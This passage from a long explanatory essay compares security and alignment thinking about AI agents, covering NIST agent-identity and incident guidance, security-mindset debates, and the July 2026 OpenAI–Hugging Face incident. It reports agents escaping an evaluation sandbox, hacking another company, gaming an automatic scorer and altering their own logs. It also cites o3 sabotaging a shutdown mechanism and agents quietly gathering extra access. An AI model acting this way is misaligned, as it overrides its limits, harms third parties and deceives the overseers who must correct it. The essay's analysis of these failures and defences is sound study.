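Existing standards have a practical advantage because companies can use them now. A company can already issue short-lived tokens that work at only one service, even if the standards need further work before they suit agents well. They also help establish who is responsible for an action, which matters a great deal in finance and health care. Agents make the consequences of old weaknesses worse because they act faster than people and try more routes. According to NIST, even an agent with strictly limited permissions may find a forgotten credential and use it to gain more access. A company would therefore have to clean up old keys across its whole network, however carefully it had set up the agent.

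NCCoE's choice probably also reflects its job, which is to build demonstrations from established standards and commercially available products. Many companies sell login servers, while full flow labels remain mostly experimental, even at Microsoft.

The post acknowledges that the approach is harder to apply to consumers. An online shop cannot control the agents its customers use, and may not be able to tell an agent from a person who typed the right password. Standards bodies have only begun to work on agent credentials that would link to a user's identity.

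On 27 October NIST published the second post in the series, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, by Booth, Fisher, Galluzzo and Tom Clancy (2026). Like the August post, it offers design advice. The centre plans more posts and publications.

### Agents that act without instructions

Another NIST document from October, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), is about agents that exceed their instructions without any attacker's help. NIST wrote it with the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, and CISA, the agency responsible for civilian cybersecurity. The document contains ten voluntary practices and defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. An action is uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed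 it.

A footnote gives prompt injection as an example of an instructed action. So if the email assistant forwards the tax records because a stranger told it to in an email, that is not in itself a control incident. But suppose the user asks only for a summary, and the assistant finds an administrator's password in an old message and uses it to search the mail of the user's colleagues. This could be a control incident, because no one told the assistant to do it and it broke an access limit. If the password had expired, the attempt might be a "near-miss", an event that carried a foreseeable risk of an incident without causing one.

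An agent that breaks into another company's computer without being told to causes both a control incident and a cybersecurity incident. The agencies distinguish the two by whether an AI system is the source of the incident or a system or its information is the target. Control incidents also include harms outside computing, such as an agent operating physical machinery without permission.

An investigator may not know at first whether someone instructed the agent to take an action. The mail server's log would look the same in either case, and failing to find a hostile message doesn't prove that none existed. Many of the technical measures work in both cases, including least privilege, a strict list of permitted network destinations, a monitored gateway for the remaining traffic, and a quick way to stop the agent. The distinction matters more after the incident, when the company has to decide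 what to fix and whom to tell.

The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. Detection has a larger role here than in the identity papers. The agencies want operators to watch for unexpected activity and to test and protect the monitors, which would make it harder for an agent to suppress the records of its own actions, as Anderson's clandestine user did. NIST, NSA and CISA also tell operators to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities, whereas designers of access lists usually assumed that most listed programs would not look for a way around the list.

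Some of the measures apply mainly to AI developers. For example, operators should restrict any channel through which an agent could copy a model's weights (the numbers that define it) or run a model where nobody can monitor it. They should use disposable infrastructure where possible and limit how agents communicate with each other. They should use AI systems to look for weaknesses only where an action outside the agreed scope couldn't harm critical systems.

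gHale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, describes the practices as aimed especially at models that companies have not yet released or that have reduced safeguards. They may also apply to companies that deploy agents on long tasks with little supervision. A small firm with an email assistant is at most a secondary audience.

*NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026), a TechRadar commentary of 3 December, argues that NIST's advice leaves victims dangerously exposed. NIST does advise operators to coordinate with affected parties and to set up a channel for outsiders to report incidents. But both measures depend on the company whose agent caused the harm, which is free to ignore them. Because the advice is addressed to the agent's operator, it gives little help to a business that discovers someone else's agent in its network.

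### Which traditions come out ahead?

Access lists and the identity systems that support them have the largest place in these documents:

| Document | Closest tradition | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's request for information, January | Several | Respondents filed in March |
| Booth and colleagues, February | Access lists, with some flow tracking | Demonstration still planned |
| Coalition for Secure AI, April | Access lists | Industry advice |
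| Five-country guidance, May | Access lists and confinement | Government advice |
| NIST's posts, August and October | Access lists, with narrower tokens | Advice, with more to come |
| NIST, NSA and CISA, October | Confinement and intrusion detection | Voluntary, version 1.0 |

Detection has its own place in NIST's work as well, since a separate report, AI 800-4, is about monitoring AI systems after deployment.

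Capabilities in the security sense are harder to find, partly because the concept paper and the August post use the word to mean what agents and products can do. But several standards in the August post serve some of the same purposes as capability tokens. Rich Authorization Requests let a program request a specific permission instead of a general scope. For example, the assistant could request permission to pay £480 to one supplier, much as in the single-payment grant described earlier. Transaction Tokens, which are still in development, would carry details of the permission through a chain of agents so that the permission can become narrower at each step. Macaroons do something similar, except that their holders can add limits without contacting a server.

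A short lifetime alone doesn't turn a credential into a capability. An assistant with a token that permits any payment for the next ten minutes still has ambient authority over the user's account until the token expires. Hardy's remedy was instead to have each request carry the authority for one particular thing.

Another standard in the post, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, moves back towards identity. A program signs each request with a secret key, and the service accepts the token only with a matching signature. As with the Model Context Protocol's handles, holding the string isn't enough, so a thief who copies the token from a log can't use it without the key. This makes delegation less convenient, because the assistant can't just hand its token to the bookkeeping agent, which needs a token bound to its own key.

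One company, the identity software maker SpruceID (2026), asked NIST for capabilities by name, calling "identity plus capabilities" the missing layer for agents. It would give both to the environment where an agent runs, along with storage and network access. In a blog post about its comments, SpruceID compares prompt injection to attempts to fool a fingerprint or face scanner, which designers expect and counter with several protections. Similarly, a limit on what an agent can do should still hold after an injection has misled the model. The company has a commercial interest in this argument, but the reasoning is consistent with the tests of Conseca and ScopeGate, where ordinary code blocked harmful actions that a model would otherwise have taken.

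### Flow control appears mostly as a question

The February concept paper comes closest to requesting information flow control. Its fifth area of interest is recording the source of prompts and data so that a system can use the source to help decide what an agent may do. That would let a bank treat a payee from the user's records differently from one in a stranger's email.

Booth and colleagues also ask how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined from several sources, and whether the user may see the result. One answer, from Denning's lattice, is to let a summary go only to people who may read all of its sources. But the six standards in the paper, as described there, cover connections, identity and access. None would attach that restriction to the summary and enforce it when the agent tried to send it.

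The five problems in the August post don't include flow tracking or prompt injection, although prompt injection had its own group of questions in February. The post is about identity, so the omission doesn't mean that NIST has dropped either subject. The October practices return to flows in a simpler form, using a list of permitted destinations and a monitored gateway to restrict where any data can go, without identifying which data is secret. Like Codex's sandbox, this approach suits an agent with a confined task better than an assistant that has to write to many people.

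### A correctly identified agent can still be misled

Several readers of NIST's August post, *Back to the Future*, objected that it had the right starting point but didn't go far enough. One comment points out that permissions limit what an agent can reach but not how it uses that access. Another describes an agent that changes tools, delegates work and finds new data during a task. Every identity may be known and every permission valid, yet nobody can tell whether the agent is still doing what the user authorised. David Forbes, of Block Vector Technologies, proposes a further check before each consequential action, in which the system refuses the action if it can't establish authority for it.

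Another criticism, from a commenter at the company Hushmesh, is that an agent's identity is only as trustworthy as the organisation that issued it, including its staff, key storage and policy software. When agents from several organisations work together, each organisation's weaknesses put the others at risk. Many of the commenters sell products or have designs to promote, which gives them a reason to find the existing standards inadequate. NIST calls identity a foundation and also recommends sandboxes and narrow permissions.

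The objection matters more for some tasks than others. If the assistant only has to summarise the day's email and pay one invoice, narrow permissions prevent it from accessing the tax records. Its identity helps the company assign those permissions and investigate the attempted theft.

If the agent also has to send the records to her accountant and answer the stranger's email, narrow permissions no longer separate the two jobs. If it sent the records to the stranger, the email would pass the mail server's checks because the identity is valid, the token is current and the recipient is permitted. To refuse the email automatically, the server would need a record that the attachment came from the tax records and a rule that only the accountant may receive them.

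## Where do security specialists and alignment researchers misunderstand each other?

Security specialists and alignment researchers could both support a rule that an AI assistant may send tax records only to the accountant. The security specialist would probably worry that a stranger's email could mislead the assistant, while the alignment researcher might worry that the assistant would send the records elsewhere for reasons of its own. The rule works in both cases, so they can agree on it without noticing that they fear different things. Defining their terms would settle some of their arguments, but they would still disagree about whether outside controls can contain a model that is trying to get past them, and about how much evidence is enough.

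### Four words with two meanings

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish the two fields by intent: AI safety aims to prevent unintended harm, and AI security aims to resist deliberate attacks. They compare this to sending a message. If Alice worries about noise on the line, she can add a checksum, a short number computed from the message, so that Bob notices accidental changes. A checksum doesn't protect against Eve, who can alter the message and compute a new checksum to match. To protect against Eve, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key.

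Under these definitions, prompt injection is a security problem and misaligned aims are a safety problem. A misaligned model is hard to classify because its developers didn't intend any harm, but a model that can work out how a check operates might get around it as Eve does. Someone who thinks of misalignment as a kind of accident could choose a checksum where they need a key.

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, a paper for the security company Trail of Bits, Khlaaf (2023) instead distinguishes safety from security by the direction of the harm. Safety means keeping a system from harming its surroundings, and security means keeping the surroundings from harming the system. Threat modelling, which identifies who might attack a system and how, belongs to security, so Khlaaf considers it the wrong tool for finding harms that a system itself causes. She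 recommends risk assessment methods from safety engineering, which identify the conditions under which a system could do harm and estimate the harm's likelihood and severity. A threat model of the email assistant would include the stranger's email. A safety assessment could also include harms that involve no attacker, such as a misread invoice or a false promise to a customer. Threat modelling can still be part of that assessment, since an attack is one way harm can occur.

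Khlaaf also objects to treating alignment as safety. In engineering terms, making a system do what people intend is a requirement, such as that a self-driving car move into the correct lane before a turn. A safety requirement limits how the car may do so. For example, it may not cross a lane boundary if another driver would have to brake or swerve at more than 2 metres per second squared. An assistant could likewise do exactly what its user wants and still harm other people, say by sending a late-paying customer forty reminders a day. Many alignment researchers would answer that good values include consideration for others. Khlaaf argues that even well-intentioned specifications lead to harms nobody explored, so the safety assessment is still necessary.

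Khlaaf found that the meaning of "red teaming" had changed too. In computer security, it tests whether an organisation can detect and respond to a staged attack. AI developers often use the term for probing a model for harmful output and then updating the model, which she would call boundary or stress testing. A company told that its assistant has been red teamed might wrongly assume that somebody checked whether its staff would notice the theft of the tax records.

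The usual meanings differ roughly like this, although plenty of people in each field use the words in the other field's way:

| Word | Security specialists | Alignment researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Preventing accidents, as in aviation | Giving models the intended aims, or preventing any serious harm from AI |
| Security | Protecting systems and data from attackers | Protecting models from theft and tampering, and sometimes people from models |
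| Threat model | An account of who might attack and how | An account of how AI could cause a disaster, with or without an attacker |
| Capability | A token that names a resource and permits its use | Something a model is able to do |

The simplest misunderstanding is over the word "capability". If a manager says that an agent needs fewer capabilities, a security specialist may take away some of its access tokens, while an AI researcher may look for a weaker model. Without its token for the payment service, the email assistant could still be just as good at finding another way to pay.

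Terms can also lose an important part of their meaning when one field borrows them from the other. In security, "zero trust" means continuously verifying every user and action. In *Towards Integrated Alignment*, Reis and La Cava (2025) draw lessons for alignment from immunology and cybersecurity, and match zero trust with continued testing for misalignment after a model's release. They acknowledge that the correspondence between the fields isn't perfect. In this case, a test may reveal that a model misbehaves, but it doesn't refuse a request, which a security specialist would expect a zero trust system to do.

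### Does it matter what the model wants?

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* tries to make security independent of the model's aims. Its case studies all involve outside attackers, but its requirements are the same whether a forbidden action results from an attack, a mistake or a misaligned model.

The paper also treats the model as a possible attacker of the trusted computing base. Every interface the model can reach has to withstand hostile use, just as the core of an operating system has to withstand any request from a hostile program. A well-behaved model makes defence easier, but security must not depend on its good behaviour alone.

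The paper explicitly leaves aside how to eliminate deceptive behaviour in models, and broader questions of existential risk. An alignment researcher may feel that this skips the main problem. But the paper's claim is narrower, because it doesn't count a forbidden action as a security violation if the system blocks it in time. If the assistant tries to send the tax records to a stranger and the mail server blocks the message, there has been no violation. An alignment researcher would be more interested in why the assistant tried, since the same model may be running elsewhere with weaker checks.

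*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* answers the objection that robust models and model-based defences are enough, especially as outside controls cost money and make agents less useful. The paper accepts that such defences can greatly reduce successful attacks, but gives two reasons not to rely on them alone. Natural language is ambiguous, so a model may misjudge what its instructions permit. A model's behaviour can also vary between runs, or change when an attacker changes the input. Adding a second model as a guard helps less than it might seem, because attackers can develop a separate attack for each model and combine them. The paper would still let models plan and reason, as CaMeL does, provided that something independent authorises their actions.

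The other objection is that a sufficiently capable model will find and exploit weaknesses in whatever confines it, a concern that grew after the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face in July 2026. Defenders of containment reply that such failures show incomplete implementations and don't prove that containment is impossible. Explicit policies also have three advantages over a model's judgement: people can explain a decision by pointing to a rule, check the rules and the software against a specification, and tighten the rules without undoing earlier restrictions. For example, if an assistant may email only five people, removing one can't give it access to a sixth. Retraining a model to refuse one kind of request doesn't guarantee that it will still refuse other kinds.

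This reply is weaker than the answer to the first objection. Tightening the rules is safe only while the software enforces them correctly, and an able model might undermine that enforcement. After any escape, a security specialist can truthfully say that somebody left a gap, but that doesn't show that people can find all the gaps before a model does. The paper itself says that such systems are difficult to build and validate, particularly when they depend on large, general-purpose services.

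An alignment researcher can also point to harm that breaks no rules. *NIST RFI Response* (Mallah, 2026), written for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, describes an agent that slowly gathers data, credentials and influence through actions that are each permitted. Suppose the assistant asks for access to one more folder every week, always with a sensible reason. By the end of the year it can read everything, and the user has approved every step. The systems paper concedes part of this point, saying that enforcing a policy doesn't show that the policy captures what people wanted. The remaining disagreement is mostly about where to put the effort. Security specialists would write better policies, while alignment researchers would also try to make sure the model isn't inclined to seek the extra access.

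Mallah adds that oversight gets harder as models improve, because more capable models are better at spotting it and at finding indirect routes that designers didn't foresee. He cites research, co-written by the institute's president, in which one model's supervision of another broke down predictably once the supervised model was more capable than its supervisor. That finding doesn't show that a mail server's fixed list of recipients would fail in the same way.

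### The agent as an insider

Companies have long worried about employees who misuse their access, and Microsoft's chief executive has proposed treating models as a similar risk. Nadella (2026), in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, writes that nobody can trace a model's behaviour to particular training data or settings, yet companies are giving these models sensitive data and important jobs. He wants to separate "the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". A company could then buy a model from any supplier and still decide for itself what the model may do. In the news report *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*, Constantin (2026) counts seven rules in the essay and quotes the phrase "Trust the model the least".

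Most of his advice is long established: give each model an identity, limit its privileges, log its activity and contain it. He places the controls outside the model and traces this principle to the 1970s, when the reference monitor was new. He also warns about using models to monitor other models. A company that can't understand its assistant gains little from a second model it can't understand either, and may end up with what he calls "nested black boxes".

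Nadella says he is "setting aside the hard problem of alignment". He says he treats models as insiders because any able actor with important access can make mistakes or be compromised, not because models are necessarily malicious. This reasoning covers an assistant that misreads an invoice or obeys a stranger's email, but it leaves out the disloyal insider, whom an alignment researcher would put first. Nadella's controls would still apply to a disloyal model, but a company that expects only mistakes and break-ins may not test those controls against an insider who studies them.

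The comparison with employees also hides some differences. Besides controlling access, companies keep staff honest through references, colleagues who notice strange behaviour, and the threat of dismissal or prosecution. Mallah, who uses the term "synthetic insider threat", points out that an agent has no social life in which colleagues could notice anything odd. The ability to find its way around a complicated organisation also helps an agent understand how that organisation monitors it, so a company can't easily get one without the other. Agents built on one model also lack the variety of character found among employees, so a thousand of them may all fail in the same way at the same time.

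Mallah cites tests by Palisade Research, in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism 79 times out of 100, as evidence that the danger isn't hypothetical. The model is now old, and the tests were structured. They show that a model can interfere with its own shutdown, which is different from secretly building up access over months. Mallah proposes watching agents covertly for long periods under realistic conditions, because a model that recognises a test might behave well only until the test is over.

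### Two replies to the same request

NIST's request for information about agent security drew replies from both communities within a day of each other. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026), dated 6 March, came from a group of identity specialists, and the Future of Life Institute's is dated 7 March. Much of the advice is the same. Both groups want narrow permissions that expire, complete logs, and fixed rules that take priority over a model's judgement. They also agree that approving every action wears people out or can't keep up with fast agents. Their reasons are quite different:

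| | OpenID Foundation group | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Most pressing worry | People lend agents their own passwords and tokens | Agents may pursue their own aims and escape human control |
| What logs are for | Showing which agent acted and who authorised it | Also showing which plans it considered |
| What a shutdown requires | Immediate revocation of the agent's identity | A mechanism that works on an agent that resists |
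| How to get companies to act | Shared standards for deciding whom to trust | Legal liability, government purchasing rules and compulsory incident reports |

The OpenID Foundation group calls separate identities for agents its most important recommendation. Its members had seen private equity firms let assistants log in as the firms' partners, and insurers let agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. In one live system, tokens lasted four months, although the group thinks most should expire within minutes. The group knows about the problem of misaligned aims, but its reply gives them only a short passage, which mentions research on "scheming", where a model deceives its users or overseers to reach a goal. The group also suggests putting agents under pressure in tests to see whether they keep to their users' intentions.

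The two groups' ideas about shutdown fit together better than either reply suggests. The bank decides which payments to accept, so if the user revokes the assistant's token, the bank refuses its payments however strongly the model resists. But revocation doesn't disable credentials that the assistant has copied from elsewhere. Mallah adds that an organisation that has handed its work to agents may forget how to do that work itself. It could then still have the right to switch the agents off but be unable to operate without them.

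Each field can also overlook what the other already knows. Hardy's compiler, which used its own authority to write where a customer told it to, is a fairly close analog of indirect prompt injection. Mallah writes that indirect prompt injection "has no analog in conventional security", though he lists confused deputy attacks later in the reply. He also says that fixed controls can't be deceived because they don't reason. They can't be persuaded, but their rules can still have bugs, as an early version of the payment checker ScopeGate did.

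### Can alignment researchers borrow the security mindset?

Some alignment researchers have wanted to learn from security for years. *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a fictional dialogue in which a security professional explains her way of thinking to a philanthropist. An "ordinary paranoid" programmer imagines attacks and blocks each one. To protect a file of passwords, he might hide it, encrypt it, and then hide the key. A programmer with a security mindset notices that this design relies on nobody being able to read the file. She removes that reliance by storing only a one-way hash of each password, a code that the computer can use to check a password but that nobody can feasibly turn back into the password. She still protects the file, in case the hash has a flaw.

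The dialogue also explains why testing with random inputs isn't enough. A one-kilobyte input can take about 10^2,400 different values. Suppose that 10^100 of them make a program misbehave. A random input then has a 1 in 10^2,300 chance of being one of them. Even testing a billion random inputs a second wouldn't find one before the end of the universe, but an attacker who understands the program might find one in an afternoon. For Yudkowsky, the important point is that something is searching for the bad inputs, whether or not it is a person with bad intentions.

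He applies this to an AI system that might improve itself overnight. The system should measure its own progress and stop at a set limit until a programmer has checked it, so that its developers don't have to guess how fast it could improve. It should also use new abilities only after an operator has approved them, so that safety doesn't depend on somebody noticing a danger in time to stop it. A security specialist would recognise this as a list of permitted actions with everything else forbidden.

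But the same attitude leads Yudkowsky and the security specialists to different conclusions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* does not assume that the model is trustworthy, and it places safeguards around it. Yudkowsky thinks that if a system would hurt people given enough power, its developers have built the wrong system. Safeguards might contain it for a while, but the developers would be relying on their own cleverness, which is the ordinary paranoid's mistake.

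Five years later, elspood (2022) took up the theme in *Security Mindset*, drawing on more than twenty years of attacking and defending software. One client had the same flaw every year because its programmers kept adding filters for the latest attack instead of changing how the site displayed users' text, which would have fixed the problem. elspood still recommends keeping lists of known failures, because people often need many examples before they see the real solution. Alignment researchers may not get as many examples, because a single serious failure could be fatal. After years of trying to make whole classes of web flaws impossible, elspood had found solutions that worked at scale for only about 80 per cent of them. Some of these solutions took dangerous functions away from programmers, and AI researchers would probably not accept similar restrictions.

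Pope (2023) makes the best-known objections to the analogy in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. Pope argues that machine learning has its own peculiar rules and that intuitions from security are a poor guide to them. Researchers can combine changes from separate training runs by adding them together. They can also swap neighbouring layers of a model with little loss of performance, whereas reordering the steps of a cryptographic protocol will probably break it. Larger models also tend to be more robust, while larger programs are usually harder to secure.

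Pope's more important argument is that training has no adversary. Users attack a model after its release, but while developers are teaching it good values, nobody is looking for flaws in their method. A misaligned model would be an adversary, but it can't retroactively sabotage the training that would have prevented it. Pope adds that a security mindset would be a terrible way to raise children.

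One answer is that a model could acquire bad aims partway through training and then work against the later stages. The Google run in which training favoured unmentioned shortcuts supports part of Yudkowsky's case for a different reason: the training process had in effect searched for a way around the monitor. But the run shows a check failing under pressure rather than a model acquiring hostile aims, so it is weaker evidence against Pope's view that good values may be fairly easy to teach.

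Pope and Yudkowsky both want developers to avoid creating hostile systems, but they disagree about how hard that is. Many security specialists don't need to settle that question, because their controls are meant to work either way.

### How good is 99 per cent?

The two fields also judge success rates differently. Pope gives two hypothetical examples. A defence that blocks 99 per cent of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers switch to the ones that get through. But a training method that produces a model with good values 99 per cent of the time is close to a complete solution, because the method doesn't get worse with use.

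Even without an adversary, a 99 per cent success rate may not be enough. Suppose developers train 100 models with this method and each has an independent 99 per cent chance of turning out well. The chance that all 100 do is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm one bad model could do and whether anyone would notice it in time.

Measured failure rates have a further limit. If n independent tests produce no failures, a researcher can be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate p is no higher than the value at which

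(1 − p)^n = 0.05,

which is about 3/n when n is large. After 10,000 clean tests, p could still be 0.03 per cent. A company whose agents make a million tool calls a day could then have 300 failures a day without contradicting the tests.

Even that estimate assumes that the tests resemble real use. Security specialists have reason to doubt this because attackers choose inputs that the testers didn't try. Alignment researchers have a different reason, which is that a misaligned model could recognise the test and behave differently. Mallah therefore considers results invalid if the evaluators haven't allowed for this.

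Security specialists prefer guarantees, but guarantees cover less than they seem to. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* separates the user's wishes in ordinary language, N, from a formal policy, P. Engineers may be able to prove that a monitor enforces P, but nobody can prove that P agrees with N on every decision in every situation the agent could reach, because N is ambiguous. For example, engineers could prove that no text labeled "tax records" reaches anyone except the accountant, but the proof wouldn't help if the user had changed accountants and forgotten to update the policy.

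Engineers also cannot yet prove much about the model itself. Khlaaf explains that the methods used to gain confidence in ordinary software assume that its behaviour follows from its design. The design of a machine learning model determines how it learns but not what it learns. Alignment researchers therefore rely largely on measurement for lack of proofs, and nobody knows how to write a proof of good values if a security specialist demands one.

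Not all security specialists expect proofs for ordinary software. elspood titled one section of a 2022 post "Assurance Requires Formal Proofs, Which Are Provably Impossible", partly because no general method can decide, for every possible program, whether it will finish. A commenter replied that provably secure software was much more achievable than many other parts of alignment, and elspood agreed that software could have proofs for many, perhaps all, of the security properties people want. The seL4 kernel is an example of how far such proofs can go. A proof of this kind could make the software that contains a model more trustworthy, but it wouldn't establish what the model would do inside it.

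### Who pays people to care?

Security specialists and alignment researchers misunderstand each other partly because of what employers pay for. Harriet Farlow worked at Australia's signals intelligence agency before founding Mileva Security Labs. In *How do we convince more cybersecurity professionals to care*, she describes two meanings of "AI security". To people in AI safety, it means protecting humanity from highly capable and possibly misaligned systems. To most cybersecurity professionals, it means protecting their employer from incidents such as data leaks, ransomware and regulatory breaches. She doesn't think these professionals reject the larger worry, only that they are paid to solve other problems.

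Farlow gives several other reasons. For over a decade, vendors have been selling security teams "revolutionary" AI products, many of which did little, so the teams are tired of hearing about AI. They also read different blogs and go to different conferences from alignment researchers. Even those who become interested often can't find a job that uses their skills. Her solution is to start with what employers will fund. She markets her course as compliance and risk management training, but it also covers attacks on models and the risks of misalignment. She reports that students finish it alarmed and wanting to do something.

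Farlow acknowledges that she sells the course and that her students chose to take it. The forum LessWrong also automatically rejected the post under its rule against text written or edited with AI. Her description of her own work may still be accurate, but one person's account is no substitute for a survey of the profession.

A reviewer of elspood's post on LessWrong had a similar impression that few people write about both security and alignment. Roytburg and Miller (2025) more carefully measured a different split, between AI safety and AI ethics, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They analysed 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83.1 per cent of co-authorships were between people in the same group. About 5 per cent of the papers provided more than 85 per cent of the connections between the groups. About half of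 the researchers with at least two papers had work that matched keywords from both groups, so the groups weren't completely separate.

These figures don't measure the gap between alignment and computer security. Roytburg and Miller treat AI security as a field related to AI safety, and their sample includes a conference on secure machine learning but none of the main general security conferences. A security paper about attacks on models could therefore have counted as safety research. The study also measured co-authorship, not citations, so it would miss alignment researchers who regularly read security papers but never co-author with security specialists.

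Employers' deadlines also affect which risks get attention. The OpenID Foundation group reports that identity teams often have only days to connect agents to company systems, so they reuse old keys instead of setting up narrow, short-lived tokens. Such a team is unlikely to test whether a model behaves differently when nobody is watching. In elspood's experience, the best predictor of how many security flaws an organisation's software had was how strongly its leaders supported security. One employer threatened to dismiss any programmer who marked a flaw as resolved without fixing it. Farlow avoided venture capital so that investors couldn't push her company to put short-term profit ahead of security, according to an interview with her, *Society, Sacrifice, and Realistic Attack Scenarios* (Pandagle, 2026).

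Mallah thinks clear legal liability would do most to make companies adopt better controls. Farlow is also hopeful about regulation, because compliance rules create training budgets, and some of the people trained may go on to work on larger risks. elspood is more doubtful. The retailer TJX paid millions of dollars in fines after one of the largest data breaches in history, but its share price soon recovered. elspood expects liability to work even less well for advanced AI. A user can still bring a claim over stolen tax records, but nobody would be left to bring one after the human extinction that elspood fears.

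## How did the two communities read the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026?

In July 2026, OpenAI models left the isolated environment where the company was evaluating them and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The evaluation, ExploitGym, measures how well models can turn software flaws into working attacks, so OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking. OpenAI had not asked the models to attack another company, and no outsider had tricked them into it. People in both fields thought the incident confirmed their existing worries.

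### Warnings from late May onwards

Most of the dates come from OpenAI's review, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. METR and Redwood Research, in the last row, are research groups that study risks from AI models.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
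| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. On-call staff trace it to agents using the message board and decide that the evaluation need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI opens a security incident. It cleans up the affected system and resumes its evaluations |
| 11 to 13 July | The intrusion at Hugging Face reaches its height |
| 13 to 16 July | Hugging Face detects and contains the intrusion, and discloses it on the 16th without knowing whose agents were responsible |
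| 19 to 21 July | An OpenAI alert leads staff to the agents. They make the link to Hugging Face on the 20th, and OpenAI discloses its part on the 21st |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its review, and METR and Redwood Research publish theirs |

The staff had found real activity behind the alert but misjudged how much it mattered, so the decision on 27 June can't be explained by security teams' habit of discounting alarms because most are false. The knowledge also didn't spread, and according to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the incident on 5 July didn't realise that the message board existed. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the agents broke out again, unnoticed, two days after the clean-up.

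Hugging Face did better. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to a system that uses language models to separate real signals from daily noise. Staff then removed the agents, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials, but the agents had already been inside the company's systems for a weekend. The first response was probably slower than Hugging Face wanted, since it later changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

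OpenAI took longer to notice. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

### Old failures in a new setting

Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, argues that the models cheated to complete a task rather than rebelled. "Was this really running amok? No," he says in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, written for people who defend networks, calls the escape a "classic containment failure" whose lessons are "older than the headline".

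The most common criticism was that the isolation was incomplete. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models could use an internal service for installing software. "Sandboxes are actually notoriously insecure," Heidy Khlaaf told TIME reporter Harry Booth (2026) in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, adding that this connection meant the environment was never truly sealed. Khlaaf, who argued for safety engineering methods in the paper described earlier, used to audit high-risk systems like those in nuclear plants, where operators often physically disconnect computers from the internet. Joshua Saxe, co-founder of Abundant Security, also thought OpenAI should have found a way to physically disconnect its test environment, though he acknowledged that he didn't know the details of the setup.

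Others thought the models had too much access. Jason Keirstead of LangGuard AI told The Stack that the models did not need the software service, because they could have asked people or other agents outside to fetch each package and leave it in a read-only location. Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, says in *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026) that OpenAI relied on an assessment made at the start of the test, when it should have reconsidered the models' permissions each time the task changed. Zhou and Zhang's survey makes much the same point about ordinary agents.

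Monitoring was the third weakness. An OpenAI employee told Booth that the company carefully monitors agents on its internal coding platform, but that models under evaluation ran on a separate system that was not monitored by default. The alert of 27 June shows that some signals still got through.

OpenAI had thought about the danger. The Stack found a talk from 1 July in which Abhishek Bhardwaj, an OpenAI engineer, explained how the company builds sandboxes and warned that models "might try to help you in an overzealous fashion" by seizing control of a machine. An alignment researcher would call this misaligned behaviour, but Bhardwaj treated it as a problem for the people who build sandboxes.

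### No attacker to blame

OpenAI wrote in its review that the models "took actions that were misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, disagreed with the view that the models had simply done as they were told. He told Scientific American that hacking another company was "definitely on the list of not okay" ways to solve the task. He thought "rogue" was a fair word for behaviour so far from what OpenAI intended, even if the models had no malicious goals.

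Some alignment researchers did not see the incident as the worst kind of misalignment. In *OpenAI’s models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face* (Nolan, 2026), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge said that the models had pursued the goal they were given in an unexpected way and showed no sign of scheming. Nolan notes that researchers call this kind of behaviour reward hacking. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told Nolan that such behaviour was becoming more common because recent models often break their users' rules when that is easier.

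Ó hÉigeartaigh was speaking in July, and the August findings make his second point less certain. Forlini reports that METR and Redwood counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, of which about 700 took part in the attack. These agents had already found a way to produce the test's answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make it accept answers they had obtained by cheating. Early news reports had said they were looking for the answers themselves. The agents also altered logs of their own actions. Deceiving a scorer is a narrower aim than deceiving the company, but the altered logs would have misled a person reading them too. The effort was pointless, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make the check the agents were trying to pass.

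OpenAI traces part of the behaviour to training. In one run, agents increasingly probed their surroundings for shortcuts and sometimes earned rewards for using them. The difficulty of the tasks also mattered, and the agents rarely gave up. Before the incident, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

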